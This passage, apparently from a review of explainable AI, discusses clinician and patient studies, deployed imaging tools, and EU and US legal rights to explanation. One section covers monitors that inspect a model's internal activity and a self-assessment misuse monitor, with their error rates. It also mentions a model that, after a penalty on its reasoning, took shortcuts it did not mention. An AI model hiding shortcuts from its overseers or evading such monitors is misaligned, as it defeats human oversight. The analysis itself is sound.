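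The Dutch AI experts were discussing tools for clinicians, so their answers don't show what they would want when looking for faults in their own models. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) comes a little closer, because its participants were software engineers. Their average trust in an AI system that reviews code was 3.99 out of 5 with full explanations, 3.77 with an intermediate version, and 3.41 with little or no explanation. The paper suggests that explanations placed in the code itself let engineers see quickly which parts had influenced the AI. But these engineers were users of the reviewing tool, whereas a data scientist reading a SHAP chart of their own model is trying to find out whether the model deserves trust. A chart that lowers their trust could therefore be more useful than one that raises it.

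Dhar and colleagues claim that auditors mostly need global explanations, but they infer this from what auditors are supposed to do, without asking them. Interviews could well complicate the claim, since an auditor investigating a complaint about one refused loan also needs an explanation of that decision.

### Patients and the people who stand in for them

*Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report on Bioengineer.org, describes a study that compared physicians with people standing in for patients in clinical scenarios. Both groups valued causal and mechanistic explanations, but the physicians were significantly less satisfied with counterfactual ones than the patient proxies were. This difference is consistent with the epilepsy specialists' preference for "because" sentences over counterfactuals.

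Counterfactuals have an obvious appeal to someone affected by a decision. *Imaginative Thought*, a review of research on counterfactual thinking, gives the example of a bank customer who learns that asking for $2,000 less would have secured the loan. The customer can act on that, but a patient given a diagnosis can't undo a symptom such as a bitten tongue and can at most dispute what caused it. Study participants standing in for patients have no driving licence at stake and no frightening diagnosis to absorb, so they may enjoy a "what if" that a real patient would find useless or upsetting.

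Patients may not ask for an explanation of the AI. In the interviews for *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, participants didn't think they needed to understand how the AI worked. A health professional's endorsement was often enough, provided that professionals still made the final decision. One participant, Ottar, said he had no basis for questioning the experts and trusted them because their explanations seemed logical to him.

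For patients like Ottar, the doctor's explanation is the one that matters. A hospital could therefore help them more by giving doctors explanations they are willing to repeat. The epilepsy specialists didn't want to repeat the ones they were given, even to a colleague.

### What raises stated trust

Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, had 275 Spanish healthcare professionals each rate 16 short descriptions of clinical AI systems, then estimated how much each detail affected their ratings instead of asking them directly what they wanted. Explainability had an effect of 0.63, about the same as a familiar interface (0.71) and agreement among the team (0.64). Stated accuracy had an effect of 0.10.

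Ríos-Díaz groups the details into outcome signals, such as accuracy, and process signals, such as explainability, and reports that process signals made up 80.3% of the total effect. That share is high partly because there were five process signals and only three outcome signals. If all eight had mattered equally, process signals would have made up 62.5%. Accuracy's effect also depends on how far apart the stated accuracies were, since a drop from 95% to 60% should worry people more than a drop to 90%. The gap between 0.63 and 0.10 is still large, and it should concern anyone hoping that explanations will help clinicians trust the right systems. In a written scenario, nobody has to use an explanation to catch an error. A developer could therefore win trust for an inaccurate model by adding a poor explanation and a familiar-looking screen.

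For *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six healthcare professionals and collected questionnaires from 41. Clinical validation and algorithmic bias ranked above explainability as factors in trust, but participants also consistently asked for explanations.

The two results are compatible if the reasons people give differ from what affects their ratings. A doctor can believe that validation matters most and still respond more to a screen that looks familiar. The studies also asked different questions. "Clinical validation" suggests trials in hospitals, which are much more reassuring than an accuracy figure in a scenario. A designer who relied on only one of these studies would think the question more settled than it is.

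People also differ in how they decide whether to trust an explanation. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), participants could see scores for how faithful explanations were to the model. In the medical part of the study, students tended to rely on these scores, and one said they couldn't tell whether the highlighted part of a lung image was correct. Doctors tended to rely on whether the explanation agreed with what they knew. Checking an explanation against medical knowledge can reveal that a model is using the wrong part of an image, but it can't detect an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. Faithfulness scores can help with that if they are sound, though different tests of faithfulness often give conflicting results.

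### Liking an explanation and understanding it

People know best whether they like an explanation, but they can be wrong about whether they understand it. Someone could sincerely rate the toy model's "because" sentence 5 out of 5 for clarity and still mispredict the model's output for the next patient.

*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites studies in which satisfaction and understanding did not always improve together. In one, counterfactual explanations raised satisfaction and trust but did not significantly improve people's predictions compared with simpler methods. In others, they improved measured comprehension but didn't always make people more satisfied. A designer who has only satisfaction ratings therefore can't tell whether an explanation improved understanding.

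Of the 33 physicians surveyed by Wagner and Schlippe, 88% agreed that it is important for an AI to explain its diagnosis. Yet half of the participants trusted false diagnoses across the methods tested. That overall figure doesn't show whether the favourite format did better or worse than the others, but the ratings alone would not have revealed the problem. In the X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues, participants likewise ranked text well above heatmaps, though text left them less accurate when the AI was wrong.

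Questionnaire wording can also assume a reason for trusting the system. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* lists items that researchers have used to measure trust, including "I trust the system as it provides interpretations of the results". Someone who trusts the system only for its accuracy has no good way to answer that. One study in the review instead used behaviour to model how people's trust changed over time as the AI made errors.

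Opinions about imagined tools need even more caution. *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026) surveyed people about a proposed system for analysing patients' reviews of healthcare. Participants who rated explanations as essential also expected to trust the system more (correlation 0.81). But 85% had never used anything similar, and people who like an idea tend to agree with any favourable statement about it.

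Preferences are better evidence about whether people will use an explanation. A doctor who finds a display tiring has a good reason to ignore it, and the clinicians who wanted short, optional explanations were describing what they could fit into a shift. But people are still only predicting their own behaviour, and records of how often they open an explanation would be more reliable.

Choosing the display with the highest trust rating can also be a mistake. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compared several displays with the Centor score, a standard checklist for the infection. Physicians and nurse practitioners gave the Centor score an average trust rating of 4.95, compared with 4.62 when the display showed the contribution of each feature and 4.65 when it showed the system's performance figures. Performance figures show that the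 system makes mistakes, so somewhat lower trust may be the right response. A survey could test this by including a few cases where the AI is wrong and asking participants what they would do, as well as how much they trust it.

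## Explanations in deployed systems and in law

Most experiments on explanations take place away from real patients and decisions. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 medical-imaging studies, of which only four evaluated explanations in what the reviewers class as prospective clinical deployment. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 review of AI for scans done at the patient's side, covered 20 studies. Fifteen didn't mention explainability, three used explanations only during development, and two showed them to clinical users, one as heatmaps and the other as boxes with confidence scores. None of the 20 tested whether users understood the explanations or made different decisions because of them.

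### Heatmaps in two emergency departments

In March 2020, UC San Diego Health installed an AI system for chest X-rays in two emergency departments. *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia*, by Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, describes how it worked. A neural network coloured each pixel by its estimated probability of showing the cloudy tissue typical of pneumonia, and physicians could view the result beside the ordinary X-ray. Over a month, research assistants collected 202 short surveys, each about one X-ray, from 45 physicians.

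Ud Din and colleagues report that these physicians did not change their diagnoses. The original paper doesn't show that. In 41 of the 202 surveys (20%), the physician said the heatmap had contributed to a decision, and could then tick one or more kinds:

| Decision the heatmap contributed to | Surveys |
|---|---|
| Treatment plan | 12 |
| Time spent in the department | 11 |
| Further tests | 11 |
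| Final diagnosis | 6 |
| Admission or discharge | 4 |
| Other | 9 |

Several physicians said they had ordered a COVID-19 test because of the AI, and that some of those tests came back positive. But the survey question was whether the heatmap contributed, not whether it changed anything, so a physician who already suspected pneumonia could have answered yes because the heatmap matched that suspicion. The study had no comparison group, and physicians could decline to take part, so it can't establish how many decisions would have been different without the AI.

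It can show even less about the format, because the heatmap was the AI's advice. Ud Din and colleagues call it a Grad-CAM map, but the network had been trained to mark the affected areas itself and gave no separate verdict for the map to explain. The designers chose a picture instead of a single probability so that physicians would weigh it together with the patient's condition. That idea is reasonable, but nobody tested it. A hospital could do so by randomly showing the probability for some X-rays and the map for others.

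The heatmap contributed nothing in 80% of surveys, but that isn't necessarily a failure. Physicians had good reason to rely mainly on their own reading, because at its best setting in earlier tests, the system missed about 17% of abnormal X-rays and flagged 27% of normal ones.

### Feedback on fetal scans

In *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans*, Bashir, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a model that checks whether an ultrasound image is good enough for measuring a fetus. The model outlines the anatomy, scores properties such as symmetry and magnification, and classifies the image from those scores. The explanation is therefore a step in the calculation, unlike a Grad-CAM map, which is computed after the classification.

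Ud Din and colleagues also count this among the four clinical deployments, which is a loose use of the term because no clinician scanned a patient with the feedback on the screen. The study's researchers recorded 122 new scans at two hospitals and tested the model on 100 of them. Separately, 46 clinicians from six Danish hospitals looked at 12 example images with the model's explanations and said whether they found the explanations useful.

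The clinicians found the outlines useful in 72.4% of ratings and the property scores useful in 75.0%. Experts found the scores useful more often than trainees did (80.1% of ratings compared with 66.7%), although trainees might seem to have more to learn from feedback. Clinicians also tended to find the feedback less useful on poor images, where correction is needed. Some of the low ratings may have been justified, since two experts who checked 120 images agreed with the outlines in 83.3% of cases and with the property scores in 74.2%.

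Because every clinician rated both formats on the same images, the study fairly compares how much clinicians liked each one, and the difference was small. But nobody rated the classification without an explanation, so the study can't show what either format added to it. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the effect on scan quality or on patients.

Another fetal ultrasound study, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, did separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice, though not in routine care. Ten clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from images. Their average error was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 days with the model's predictions and 14.3 days with explanations as well. The last improvement was not statistically significant. Ten people are too few to rule out a small benefit from the explanations, but most of the gain came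 from the predictions.

### Monitors for models in use

AI developers also rely on explanations after releasing a system, to watch for misuse and unwanted behaviour. Lindsey writes that it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, which turn that activity into text, are one possible basis for such a monitor.

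Text from these autoencoders often includes false details. An auditor has time to check them, but a monitor has to respond to far more conversations with far less checking. The text is therefore better suited to prompting a closer look than to being the sole basis for blocking something.

Developers still want such monitors because the easier method, reading what a model writes, may be getting worse. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model less monitorable than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

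Another monitor at Anthropic uses a written explanation without looking inside the model. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence explanation. The method has been in use since June 2026 and has found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

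On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another AI system, much as fidelity measures a surrogate's agreement with the model it explains, so they don't show how often either system was right.

Even a 1% false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, then out of a million conversations the monitor would flag 780 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 93% of its flags would be wrong. A sentence that points to the suspicious request would help a reviewer sort through the flags. The reviewer can also check that sentence against the conversation, which isn't possible for a claim about the model's internal activity. The detection rates don't show whether the sentence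 gives the real cause of the flag.

### What chatbots show of their reasoning

Chatbot makers have to decide how much of a model's written reasoning to show users. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it hid the original reasoning and displayed a summary written by the model. OpenAI said it wanted to be able to monitor the reasoning for problems such as attempts to manipulate the user, so it didn't want to train the reasoning to comply with policies or please users. It also didn't want users to see reasoning that lacked this training. Its other stated reasons were user experience and competitive advantage.

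The Chinese company DeepSeek displayed the full reasoning of its R1 model in January 2025. Anthropic did the same with Claude 3.7 Sonnet a month later, saying that visible reasoning would help users understand and check answers. It also warned that the reasoning might not faithfully reflect how the model reached its answers, and that people might use it to find ways around the model's safeguards. With Claude 4, in May 2025, Anthropic began using a smaller model to summarise long reasoning, though it said most reasoning was short enough to appear in full. Companies often change these policies from one model to the next.

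OpenAI's safety argument has gained some support since then. In the training run that Google described, a penalty accidentally applied to a model's reasoning, and afterwards the model took more shortcuts that it didn't mention. Training a model's reasoning to look acceptable to the public could have a similar effect. The competitive argument is that rivals could use the full text to train their own models, but withholding it for that reason doesn't benefit users.

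A summary is easier to read, but it can leave out what a careful reader most needs. Suppose a chatbot's reasoning on the toy patient includes "The letterhead is from an epilepsy clinic, so a seizure is likely. The bitten tongue fits too." A summary might keep only the bitten tongue, which is a plausible medical reason, and hide the influence of the letterhead. Users who see only the summary can't tell whether the model or the summariser left something out.

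### The right to an explanation under EU data protection law

People affected by an automated decision can have a legal right to an explanation. Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organisation what data it holds about them. If the organisation uses that data to make significant decisions by automated means alone, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

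The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to a concise, easily accessible and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet that standard. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If a company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

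If a licensing authority automatically withdrew the driving licence of anyone the toy model classed as having had a seizure, a good answer for the patient with all three signs would be: "The system used your bitten tongue, your confusion and your pallor. Without the bitten tongue, it would not have classed this as a seizure. Without the confusion, the result would have been the same." Each statement is true of the model, and the patient can see at once that the bitten tongue is the point to dispute.

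The one-line rule, "If tongue bite, then seizure", is just as easy to read, but for the patient with only confusion it describes a procedure that the system didn't apply. The words "actually applied" make faithfulness part of the legal standard, alongside intelligibility. A company that answers with a surrogate therefore needs to check that the surrogate correctly explains the decision about that person, even if its average fidelity is high.

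This right has a large gap because a decision made by a person who merely consults an AI system is usually not automated in the GDPR's sense. The Court narrowed the gap in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on the score.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers more of the cases in which a person makes the final decision. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including many used in credit, hiring, education and public benefits. Someone who is significantly affected by the decision and believes it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU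 law doesn't already provide such a right.

Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that classify and govern high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for the uses that Article 86 covers. The proposal didn't change Article 86's own date. But the right depends on a system counting as high-risk, so postponing the classification rules could make the right hard to use in the meantime. These dates may have changed since the proposal.

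None of the four forms satisfies Article 86 by itself, because each explains the AI's output and not how people used it. Suppose a bank employee rejects a loan after seeing a low AI score and an unexplained gap in the applicant's income. Even a perfect chart of the score would not show how much the employee relied on it, or whether the gap alone would have led to a rejection. The bank has to record that separately, and a written explanation is the natural place for it.

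### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law gives loan applicants a narrower but more specific right. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must state the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. "You did not reach our minimum score" is not specific enough. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must relate to factors the system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if its relevance would puzzle the applicant. The reasons must therefore be faithful as well as specific, so a lender can't replace an odd reason with a more sensible one, as Liedeker and colleagues did in their sentences for physicians.

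The commentary also says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and describes two ways of choosing them. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. In this invented example, the pass mark is 70 and the applicant scores 55:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
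|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 20 | 35 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Income | 25 | 22 | 20 |

The applicant lost the most points on payment record (15) when compared with people who barely passed, but on length of credit history (15) when compared with all applicants. Both methods are acceptable, so the main reason on the notice can depend on which comparison the lender chooses, just as integrated gradients depend on the choice of baseline. In this case, listing both factors would avoid most of the problem.

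A notice can meet the rules without helping the applicant much. The commentary doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so they can write "length of residence" even though "too short a period of residence" would be clearer. They also don't have to state what change would have led to approval, the kind of information the EU Court suggested.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US federal regulator, said in its 2022 and 2023 guidance on AI lending that lenders can't excuse vague notices by saying their model is too complex to explain. If lenders use post hoc explanations, they must be able to confirm they are accurate. They also can't pick the nearest reason from the regulator's sample form if it isn't the real one. The CFPB can withdraw such guidance quickly, as it did with 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give specific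 reasons would remain because it comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B.

### Testing the four forms against the three duties

The table gives an interpretation of how each form of explanation would fare if it were the only thing an organisation sent to the person affected. Courts have not ruled on most of these cases.

| Form | GDPR access right | Article 86 | US credit notice |
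|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap or bar chart | Unlikely to be intelligible without words | Omits how people used the output | Enough only if labels state the specific reasons |
| Written explanation | Yes, if it is faithful and says how the data led to the result | Yes, if it also covers the AI's role in the decision | Yes, if it names the actual principal reasons |
| Arguments for and against | Probably, if the system used them | Only if they include the human decision-maker's reasons | Yes, if the arguments for refusal are specific |
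| Surrogate model | Only if it gives a true account of this person's case | Omits how people used the output | Risky, because it may rely on factors the system didn't score |

Written explanations work best because they can include whatever each law requires, not because they are more accurate. A lender, for example, can calculate attributions and list the largest negative ones as reasons. Those reasons are accurate only if the calculation is sound, which the applicant usually cannot check.

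The duties also differ in how much an organisation can leave out. A US notice can omit everything that counted in the applicant's favour. Someone who wants to contest a decision under EU law may need those factors too, and an argument-based explanation would show them.

A patient whose doctor makes a diagnosis with help from the toy model might have no right to an explanation under any of these three laws. The GDPR right usually doesn't apply when the doctor makes the decision. Diagnostic software generally counts as high-risk under the AI Act because it is a medical device, and Article 86 doesn't cover systems classified as high-risk for that reason, although it does cover AI for emergency triage. Laws on medical records and informed consent may entitle the patient to information about the diagnosis, but the doctor could provide that without explaining how the model reached its output.
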